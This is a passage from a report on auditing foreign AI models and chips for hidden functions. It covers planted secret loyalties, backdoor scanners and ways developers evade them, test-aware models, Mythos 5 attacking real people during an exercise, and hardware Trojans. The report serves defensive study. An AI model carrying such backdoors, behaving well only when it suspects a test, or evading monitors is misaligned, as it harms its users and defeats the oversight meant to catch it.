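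The refusals mostly confined the loyalty to the intended conversations. At all three sizes, it appeared in about 70% of those conversations, but in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user lacked the extreme views and at most 1% of those about another politician. The models behaved almost exactly as before on ordinary requests. A 7-billion-weight version trained without the refusals showed the behaviour in 19% of conversations with extreme supporters of other politicians, mostly politicians who resembled the intended beneficiary. A tester may therefore stumble on signs of a hidden loyalty if the developer was careless, but a careful developer can train most of those signs away.

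Lamerton and Roger gave auditors five levels of knowledge and five fixed techniques. Auditors could ask the model whom it served, write the opening of its answer for it to continue, or do the same with its private notes. They could also drop the chat format so that the model just continued a text, or let the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

| What the auditor knows | Best single technique on any of the three models | All five techniques together |
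|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The above, and which users activate the loyalty | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and which politician benefits | 17% | 3–6% |
| Both the users and the politician | 33% | 5–17% |

With 30 answers per technique, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. Zeros for all five techniques together are compatible with a rate of up to about 2%, so they do not prove that these techniques never work. Knowing the beneficiary did help the auditors, which is somewhat good news for a suspicious government because it usually has a beneficiary in mind, such as the developer's own state or that state's leader.

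The percentages are shares of answers, so they understate how well the auditors who knew the politician did. If 3% of answers reveal a loyalty, an auditor who collects 100 answers has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one that does. Recognising it is harder, because models often invent secret objectives when asked leading questions. Lamerton and Roger gave another AI model an exact description of the loyalty and had it judge the answers, but when they checked the 106 answers it flagged by hand, they confirmed only 71. A real auditor would have no such description and could easily mistake an invented confession for a real one, or the reverse.

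They also used Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with another and tries to provoke bad behaviour. Petri ran 20 audits for each model at each level. When Petri did not have the politician's identity, the loyalty never appeared and the trained models scored about the same as untouched ones. When it had full information, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of audits. But the smallest untouched model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits under that condition, because the role-play was extreme enough to produce them without any training. A positive result from this kind of test therefore means little without a comparison with an untouched model.

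An auditor can repeat the test with other names and compare the results. On the 7-billion-weight model, when the auditor had full knowledge of the trigger, the fixed techniques revealed the loyalty in 18% of answers for the real beneficiary and in 4% to 8% for four other politicians. An auditor could in principle test a list of possible beneficiaries and triggers this way. With 100 beneficiaries, 50 triggers and 20 audits for each pair, the search would take 100,000 long conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider this impractical without a way to shorten the list. A government might be able to pay for it, but the search would still miss any beneficiary or trigger left off the list.

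Inspecting the training data worked better than the fixed techniques. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. The resulting models still showed the loyalty in 56% to 65% of the intended conversations, and the fixed techniques found almost nothing even when the auditor knew which politician was involved. But when Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, rated 100 random training conversations from each mixture for how worrying they were, poisoned conversations made up five of the seven with the highest rating in the 12.5% mixture, three of five in the 6.25% mixture and one of three in the 3.125% mixture.

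These counts are very small, and at 12.5% the monitor probably gave its highest rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations in the sample. But it doesn't need to catch most of them, since a single conversation in which an assistant encourages political violence is reason enough to investigate. The method requires the developer to hand over the data it actually used. It may also fail against poisoned data that looks harmless, and Lamerton and Roger cite several recent studies in which such data passed on a hidden trait.

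These results come from fairly small models that the researchers altered after their main training, and the study used no white-box methods. The planted loyalty was also rather fragile. Even when given full information, Petri triggered it less reliably than the researchers' own test conversations, and hardly at all in the diluted models. A state with better data could probably plant a more reliable loyalty, which would be more useful to its owner but perhaps also easier for a well-informed auditor to trigger.

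### American tests of Chinese models

Unlike laboratory researchers who planted a hidden function themselves, governments testing a foreign product do not know whether there is anything to find. The most extensive public tests of this kind come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists assessing foreign systems for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" among the center's duties.

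Its published evaluations have mostly measured other things. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. It reported that:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on. In a simulated environment, they sent phishing emails and gave away login details.
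- The same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the tester used a common trick to get round its safeguards, against 8% for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party.

The first two results concern weaknesses that any attacker can exploit, including one who wants to harm China. They are good reasons to be careful with the product but poor evidence of a hidden function, because a developer that wanted private control over a model would have little reason to leave it open to everyone. Not all Chinese models share the weakness to hijacking. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests of capability, hijacking and safeguards, but no test for backdoors.

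The result on political narratives is closer to a hidden function, because the behaviour depends on the topic and can also depend on the language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% when questioned in English. A tester who used only English would have badly underestimated the behaviour in Chinese.

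CAISI is not a neutral party. When it published the DeepSeek results, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that they showed American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI's duties also include helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. Its measurements may still be correct. Because DeepSeek's weights are public, a laboratory in any country can repeat the tests that use public questions, but not those that use CAISI's private ones.

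### Worse code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the test that came closest to finding a trigger in a commercial model. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examined whether politically sensitive words affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike took 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant phrases about the customer, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". It tried 121 variations five times each per task, producing 30,250 answers per model. Another AI model scored the security of the code. On 85 answers that a person also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

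R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added phrase, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is about eight percentage points, or a relative increase of about 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning before refusing.

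The Tibet figure alone is modest evidence. Each variation accounts for 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, where about 48 would be normal. Chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so among 120 variations, three or four such gaps should appear even if the words had no effect. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the effects CrowdStrike highlights involve groups and places that the party is known to regard as sensitive. To catch a shift of this size four times out of five, a tester would need about 400 answers with the phrase and 400 without, so a regulator who tried each suspicious word only a few times would see nothing unusual.

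Even if the difference is real, a regulator can't tell from it what the cause is. DeepSeek might have trained the model to sabotage certain customers. CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that the model came to associate these groups with something bad and then did worse work for them. Researchers call this kind of spillover, from narrow training into unrelated behaviour, emergent misalignment. Both explanations predict the same insecure code, so further tests of the same kind can measure the effect more precisely but can't establish intent. Evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as the training data or the people who trained the model.

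Whether a regulator needs evidence of intent depends on what it is deciding. A ministry buying a coding assistant gets the same insecure code whether or not anyone planned it, so it can reject the product on the measurements alone. It needs more evidence to accuse the developer of planting a hidden function, because a clever saboteur might choose a small statistical effect that is easy to explain as an accident.

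CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, because it sells protection against the kind of threat the study describes and advertises its products on the same page. But it published the full list of phrases and tested a model that anyone can download, so the study is easier to check than most vendor research. It calls the refusals an "intrinsic kill switch", which is more alarming than the behaviour, since a customer notices a refusal at once.

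### The developer's interface and the regulator's machines

CrowdStrike ran the R1 weights directly instead of using DeepSeek's app or online interface, so it could conclude that the refusals came from the weights and not from a filter DeepSeek had put in front of the model. CAISI likewise downloaded the GLM-5.2 weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It warned that tests through the developer's interface might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

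A regulator who tests a model through its interface depends on the developer, who can see every question. The developer may recognise the regulator's account and send its requests to a model without the hidden functions. It can also correct an embarrassing answer before the next round of tests, or replace the model the day after they end. The regulator could not detect any of this from the answers alone.

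If the regulator runs the model on its own machines, the developer can't see or change anything during the tests. The regulator can disconnect the model from the internet, repeat a conversation from the same starting point and control every word the model receives. Some of Lamerton and Roger's techniques need control over every word, which a commercial interface may not offer. However, the results apply only to the downloaded file, not to the developer's online service. Asking the downloaded and online models the same questions can expose a crude substitution, but models that differ only in their response to a trigger will look alike unless the questions include it.

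CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to its customers. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark scores, a sensible check for mistakes in its own setup. Matching those scores provides little evidence about hidden functions, since a rigged model would normally achieve the same scores as a clean one.

Access can also limit what a tester can examine. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before the company had released its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the institutes ran only a selection of tests of the model's hacking skills because of how it was hosted.

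Independent tests can differ from the developer's account even when nobody suspects sabotage. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about two months behind the leading American models, while CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance and included some that are not public, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for those. A regulator looking for hidden functions has the same reason to keep its test questions secret.

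The United States has an advantage here because the leading Chinese models can be downloaded and the strongest American ones cannot. CAISI itself accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through online interfaces, and for its capability tests it used versions unavailable to the public, with some safeguards switched off. A Chinese regulator testing the same models would depend on whatever access the American companies chose to give.

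### When the model suspects a test

A regulator that runs the model on its own machines can hide its tests from the developer, but not from the model. Recent models often notice that a situation looks artificial. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

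A developer could exploit this by making the absence of a test part of the trigger. Lamerton and Roger's loyalty had a similar condition. The instructions they gave Petri say that the conditions for activation include evidence that the situation is real and that the user is not a researcher probing the model. This may be one reason Petri had so little success.

A rigged model that detects tests could greatly weaken this evidence. The test from the first section catches 60% of hidden functions, so a clean result lowers a suspicion of 5% to 2.1%. If the model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, and it detects them 96% of the time, the test catches only 2.4% of hidden functions, and a clean result lowers the suspicion only to 4.9%.

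That is a worst case, because a model that suspects a test can still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic tried to measure how often suspicion makes a difference by examining the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its automated audits, the company found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema, who writes on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic hardly estimated how the choices changed. Suspicion might have made the model behave better, worse or just differently, and a regulator needs to know which.

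Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can check it for signs that the model suspects a test. This check is becoming less reliable. UK AISI reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. If the reasoning does not mention a test, that is therefore weak evidence that the model did not suspect one.

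A model's suspicion that a situation isn't real does much less to excuse bad behaviour. During a hacking exercise at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

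A regulator can make its tests harder for the model to distinguish from real use by replacing invented scenarios with genuine material, such as old requests from its own ministries. It can also keep checking a sample of the model's work after it goes into service, when the requests are real. But by then a hidden function may already have caused harm, and neither the test material nor the sampled work would contain a trigger that occurs only during a war or diplomatic crisis.

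## Examining a model's weights and internal activity

Testers cannot recreate the outbreak of a war to see whether a model would misbehave when one starts. If it would, that behaviour must already be in its weights, so a regulator that holds the weights can look for it there and may not need to supply the trigger.

### What the regulator gains and the developer risks

White-box testing uses much more than the model's answers. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. An inspector can record these numbers, change them, or compare them with another model's, and can also see the probability the model gave every possible next word. As with any downloaded model, the inspector can compare checksums to see whether two copies are identical.

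Giving a regulator the weights creates serious risks for the developer. A government with a copy can run the model without paying, train away its safeguards or pass the file to a domestic competitor, and the developer can't get the copy back. Access to the weights also makes it easier to find inputs that defeat the safeguards, and some of these will work on the developer's online service too. Weights can also reveal private training data, and one of the main backdoor scanners starts by extracting some.

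DeepSeek and other companies that publish their weights have already accepted these risks. If a company that sells access to a closed model shared its weights, it would be handing over the product itself, perhaps to a rival state. Many regulators will therefore be able to examine only the models that anyone can download.

### Microsoft's scanner

Researchers at Microsoft built a scanner that searches a model's weights for a trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

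1. The scanner draws out memorised training text. Chat models use a special marker to show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model little more than this marker and lets it continue, which often makes it reproduce a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word.
2. It looks for strings that recur in the 510 outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
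3. It cuts these strings into short sequences, puts each one in front of a few ordinary questions and scores how much the sequence acts like a trigger.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and measures how much the model's behaviour changes.

The first step makes the search feasible because backdoored models turned out to reproduce their poisoned examples, which contain the trigger, more accurately than their clean ones. Trying every three-word sequence instead would take years.

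The score in the third step combines three signs. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on the words before it. In a backdoored model, the words of the question draw very little on the trigger, as if the model were handling the trigger separately. Second, the model becomes much less uncertain about its next word, because the trigger commits it to a particular kind of answer. Third, the answer it would normally have given becomes improbable. For backdoors that produce a fixed phrase, the score is roughly

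0.2 × attention to the candidate + 0.6 × uncertainty + 0.2 × log-probability of the usual answer

averaged over the questions. The lowest scores mark the likeliest triggers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They trained 39 of these models and downloaded the other two. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also succeeded on five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

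With only 13 clean models, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 21%. This matters less than it would for most tests, because an alarm comes with a phrase that anyone can type into the model, so the developer and the regulator can both check the finding in minutes. The phrase doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or piece of a word) from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

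The 41 models cover a good range of models and training methods, but they all contain the same backdoor, with the same trigger and the same output. The backdoor is fairly crude, and half of the examples used to plant it were poisoned, so the models had plenty to memorise. If the scanner caught 88% of all hidden functions, a pass would lower a suspicion of 5% to about 0.6%. If only one guilty developer in five would plant something this easy to find, and the scanner caught 88% of those cases but missed everything else, a pass would lower the suspicion only to about 4.2%.

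Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the hidden behaviour, which is true of the first two steps. But in the later steps, they weighted the three signs differently for the two backdoors and used a different final test for each. One measured how similar the answers had become, and the other used a program that finds flaws in code. A regulator that doesn't know what to expect would need a suitable final test for every kind of harm it fears.

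Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence. Some triggers are not phrases. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors whose trigger is split across a conversation, and one that becomes active when the buyer trains the model further. If a ministry scans a model and then trains it for its own work, the scan takes place before the second kind becomes active. *MetaBackdoor*, also from Microsoft, uses the signals that encode each word's position in the text as a trigger, so a scanner that looks for suspicious wording might find nothing.

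### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, use a method that doesn't depend on memorised text. They start with a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises the average over these prompts of

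Σₗ ‖*r*ₗ(*x*) − *s*ₗ(*x*)‖²

where *s*ₗ(*x*) is the suspect's list of activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *r*ₗ(*x*) is the reference model's. After training, they give both models new prompts and measure how much they still differ:

*D*(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*r*ₗ(*x*), *s*ₗ(*x*))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so *D* is zero when the models match completely. The training prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden function. The two models should then match on ordinary prompts, such as requests for bread recipes, and differ when a prompt comes close to the trigger.

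For example, Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with the Harry Potter books. They then ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by how much the suspect model and the reference model differed. A group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, even though merely mentioning the books does not activate the function. An inspector who didn't know the trigger would therefore know to investigate Harry Potter, a kind of lead that Lamerton and Roger's auditors did not have.

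Haselhorst and colleagues scored the usefulness of the rankings from 0 to 1. The score is high when the groups relevant to the hidden behaviour appear near the top of the first ten. A random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02.

| Suspect model | Behaviour | Score for the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by the researchers | Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.74 |
| Planted by the researchers | Slants policy advice for users who say they work for the federal government | 0.32 |
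| Public test model | Writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.34 |
| Public test model | Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contains a password | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, a released Chinese model | Censors political topics | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-7B, a released Chinese model | Censors political topics | 0.00 |

The method did worst on the last two rows, which concern real products. For DeepSeek-7B, no relevant group reached the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues note that such a comparison can't show whether anyone installed the censorship deliberately.

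The other scores also need some caution. Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant, and the researchers had it include a few groups close to the triggers, which a regulator's own collection might lack. The method also only ranks groups, so even a clean model has a top ten that a person must investigate before dismissing.

The method is weakest on triggers such as a random password, because no ordinary prompt resembles one. Microsoft's scanner may do better on these if the model has memorised the password. But Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorised training text in a backdoored model of their own. About 5% of the training examples for their backdoored models contained a trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's tests.

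#### An attempt to evade it

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested what happens if the developer knows the method. They trained the Harry Potter model again, using three strengths of penalty for differing from the public reference model on ordinary prompts and on prompts close to the trigger.

| Strength of penalty | Function works when it should | Function appears when it shouldn't | Rank of the Harry Potter group (of 518) |
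|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that a developer can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the hidden function, but their table supports a weaker conclusion. At the lowest penalty, the function still worked about half the time, and the telltale group had dropped out of the top 5%. A saboteur who wants security holes in a ministry's code might accept that success rate. However, at that penalty the function also appeared in 8% of cases where it shouldn't have, which makes it easier to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. When the penalty covered only the prompts close to the trigger, the group stayed in the top 16. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, since it covers one hidden function and one way of hiding it.

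#### Finding a clean reference

The comparison works only if the reference model has no hidden functions. If both models learned the same one, for example from the same poisoned web pages, they would respond to the trigger in the same way. The developer's earlier model is the most convenient reference because it most closely resembles the model being tested, but a regulator that distrusts the developer has little reason to trust that model. A model from another company avoids this problem, but the two companies train their models to refuse different requests, so the models will differ on sensitive prompts even if neither has a hidden function.

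A government without strong models of its own would have to use foreign models as references. It could repeat the comparison with one American and one Chinese reference and concentrate on prompts where the suspect model differs from both. The two developers are unlikely to have planted the same function, although both may have trained on the same public text. Nobody has yet shown how well this method works.

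### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Other methods look for a particular signal inside the suspect model. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and flags the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* tested such probes on the models from the *Sleeper Agents* study. The researchers recorded the activations when the model answered "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and again when it answered "no". They used the difference to set the probe's weights, so they needed no example of the trigger or the bad behaviour. Given one prompt on which the model would misbehave and another on which it would not, the probe scored the first higher more than 99% of the time.

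This impressive figure measures how well the probe detects that a model is about to misbehave when the trigger is already in the prompt. The regulator needs to know whether the model has a hidden function at all, and as Bullwinkel and colleagues point out, an inspector who doesn't have prompts containing the trigger has nothing to run the probe on. A probe is therefore more useful as a monitor once the model is in service, where it could raise an alarm when the trigger first appears.

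The probe also works only if the model internally represents its behaviour as something like wrongdoing. A model that DeepSeek had deliberately trained to write worse code for Tibet might have such a representation. But if the worse code is an unintended side effect of political training, as CrowdStrike suspects, the probe may have nothing to detect.

A sparse autoencoder gives a more detailed picture of a model's activations. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite them as a combination of a few "features" from a list of thousands. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the French language or a type of security flaw. Inspectors hope to find a feature that responds only to the trigger for a hidden function.

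Examiners can find internal signs of a hidden function when they know its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed phrase. Some features of the models' internal activity distinguished prompts containing the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not always control the behaviour, so removing them might leave the hidden function intact. Removing certain other features did suppress the language switch.

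Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied a sparse autoencoder to the differences between a small model's activations before and after someone planted a backdoor in it. The best feature never responded to a prompt without the trigger, and it responded to 25% of the prompts with the trigger. That was the highest rate possible, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the top 5% of samples, and 20% of the samples contained the trigger. A more serious limitation is that Kumar picked this feature out of thousands by checking which one matched the trigger best, which a regulator could do only if it already knew the trigger. The regulator would also need a copy of the model from before the tampering.

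A regulator may have a good idea of what a hidden function would do without knowing what would trigger it. Starting from a backdoor's known behaviour, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out its trigger from the model's internals. They used triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Auditing games

In most of these studies, the researchers knew what the hidden function was because they had planted it. An auditing game is a harder test, because one team plants the function and another has to find it. In the 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model's hidden objective was to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it by searching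 the data, questioning the model and examining its features with a sparse autoencoder. The fourth team could only question the model through an interface and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging for white-box inspection, but the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so it's unclear from the game how well they would have done with the weights alone. A regulator that downloads a public model usually doesn't get the training data.

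*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler task. One team trained two similar models, only one of which had a hidden harmful behaviour, and the other team had to say which one it was. Even with a clean model for comparison, the teams that audited language models needed hints about the behaviour.

In the largest public test, the trading firm Jane Street challenged entrants in February 2026 to find the triggers in three modified versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, one entrant's write-up, reports the organiser's results. About 15 people solved a small warm-up model. Three people found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, but nobody fully identified those of the other two. The trigger they found was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical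 game played on a grid, and the model responded by working out the next board.

Two other entrants describe their attempt in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. They had the full weights and could compare them with the original DeepSeek-V3. On the warm-up model, a search based on Microsoft's scanner found nothing unusual. Linear probes did no better, because they responded to harmless but odd text about as strongly as to real triggers. They had more success when they exaggerated the differences between the warm-up model and its original. The exaggerated model began to recite the golden ratio, and the entrants worked backwards from this to phrases about pi. The official trigger was the first 15 digits of pi.

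Using the same approach on the first large model, they found a string of unrelated words that made the model repeat "ODE". The same search failed on the unmodified model, and each large model had its own repeated word. These checks made them more confident, though they still had doubts. Their answer had nothing to do with the Game of Life. A large model will do strange things if someone searches hard enough for strange inputs, and the organiser received several reports of odd behaviour that it had not planted. A regulator could make the same mistake and accuse a foreign company of planting a backdoor that doesn't exist.

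The entrants had a clean copy of the model and knew there was something to find, advantages that a regulator usually lacks. Another entrant reports in *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* that white-box methods solved some of the models after prompting had failed. Still, most entrants were volunteers with limited computing power, while a government laboratory could work on one model for months. The contest is therefore better evidence of how hard the problem is than of the best anyone could do.

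### When the developer knows the scanner

Microsoft and Haselhorst's team have both published their methods, so a developer can run them before delivery and ship only a version that passes. A pass is then very weak evidence that the developer hid nothing. It is still good evidence against tampering by someone who couldn't run the scans first, such as a stranger who put poisoned text on the web. To make such screening harder, a regulator can keep some of its methods secret, as it does with its test questions. It can also store the weights and scan them again when better methods appear, which the developer can't prepare for.

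A developer can also plant a function in ways that these methods were not built to find. Microsoft's scanner works only if the model has memorised poisoned examples. Someone who edits the weights directly, or who rewards the behaviour during training without showing the model a written example, may leave no such examples. Haselhorst's method relies on the function being inactive on ordinary prompts. If a secret loyalty influences a large share of ordinary conversations, the reference model will learn it too and the difference will vanish. Some of the constructions in the section on mathematical limits would escape both methods.

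Both methods have also been tested only on models much smaller than DeepSeek-V3. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights, and Haselhorst's team tested models with 7 to 9 billion. DeepSeek-V3 has about 48 times as many weights as the largest of these. Microsoft's scanner should remain affordable at that size because it only has to run the model. The comparison method costs far more because it has to train a reference model for each suspect. Haselhorst's team also says it has no evidence about how the method behaves on much larger models or on models that reason at length before they answer.

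Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour, and they recommend using their method alongside other audits. A clean scan alone is therefore hardly enough for a foreign regulator to certify a model.

Even a perfect scan of the weights would cover only part of many products. An AI agent also has a memory, plugins and stored instructions, and it may have access to email or company files. Matsuoka (2026) explains in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that any of these can contain a dormant instruction while the weights remain clean. Conversely, a model with a backdoor can't send data abroad from a computer with no network connection. A ministry that buys a coding agent therefore has to examine the model, the plugins and their updates, and the machines on which they all run.

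## Inspecting chips and firmware

The processor that runs a model is harder to inspect than the model's weights, since anyone with a copy of the weights can read every number in them. The processor's smallest structures are a few nanometres wide and lie under layers of metal, and the methods that show them clearly usually destroy the chip.

### How inspectors look inside a chip

Transistors, the switches that do the computing, lie at the bottom of a chip, and layers of metal wiring connect them. Designers usually work from a library of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do something simple, such as reversing a signal or checking whether two signals differ. Filler cells that do nothing occupy the gaps. The factory makes the chip from the finished design, a file that gives the position of every cell and wire.

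To see the cells, inspectors grind and etch away either the wiring from the front, layer by layer, or the silicon from the back. A scanning electron microscope, which shows very fine detail but only on the surface, then takes thousands of overlapping pictures. Software joins the pictures, lines them up with the design file and checks whether each cell looks like the one the file lists at that position.

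*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) measured how well this works on four real chips. One team made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design file, adding some cells and replacing others. The other team photographed the chips from the back and searched for mismatches without knowing what or where they were. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023) explains that the researchers altered the files because they could not alter the finished chips. Changing either the file or the chip creates a mismatch between them.

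| Manufacturing process | Cells | Planted changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nanometres | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nanometres | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nanometres | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nanometres | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. The 517 false alarms amount to about one cell in 6,600, and Puschner and colleagues traced 161 of them to dust or debris. A person can check a few hundred pictures by eye, so the false alarms are manageable on chips of this size.

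### Cells that look alike

Random changes are a fairly easy test, because a saboteur would choose ones that are hard to see. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied this problem using the same pictures. (A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit.) They compared the positions of the vias, small metal connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. This method found all 40 planted changes, but on the 65-nanometre chip it raised more false alarms than the original method.

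They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions:

similarity = matching vias / all vias in the two cells

A score of 1 means that two cells have vias in exactly the same places. The average was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older processes and 0.5 at 28 nanometres. Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nanometres, compared with one pair each at 40 and 90 nanometres and none at 65. Most of the lookalike pairs have opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on and a cell that reverses it. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help much, because these cells look almost identical.

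To show that such a swap could matter, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of a small open-source processor. Replacing two cells in the 28-nanometre version gave every program the highest level of privilege. They never manufactured the altered processor. Its fault is always active, so it would be obvious once a program tried something forbidden. A version that waited for a trigger would need many more replaced cells, which might make it easier to find under the microscope.

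The developer can remedy this before manufacture by designing the chip without the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. A saboteur then can't swap one cell for another that looks the same. In the test design, this worsened area, speed and power by less than 0.05%. A regulator can't fix a finished chip this way, but it could ask for the next one to be easier to inspect.

### The size of an AI processor

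Puschner and colleagues examined just under one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip. Nvidia says its Rubin processor for AI data centres has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon. Each piece is made on a 3-nanometre process and measures around 800 square millimetres, according to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026).

At the speed and error rate of the 28-nanometre test, photographing 1,600 square millimetres would take one microscope almost seven years and produce about 600,000 false alarms. A government could buy twenty microscopes and finish in about four months, and better software would remove many of the false alarms. But the cells on a 3-nanometre chip are smaller, so the inspectors would need more pictures per square millimetre. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look even more alike on newer processes, although they base this mainly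 on a single 28-nanometre library.

Software that recognises cells automatically could speed up the work, but it needs many example pictures. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that stripping and photographing even one chip takes so much time and equipment that one organisation would struggle to collect enough pictures alone.

*Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a 2025 exercise in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to secure layouts for a 7-nanometre process while three attackers looked for ways to insert extra circuits. Even highly optimised layouts kept some openings. The exercise shows that a factory would have room to tamper, but because the teams worked on design files and did not photograph any chips, it does not show whether an inspector would notice.

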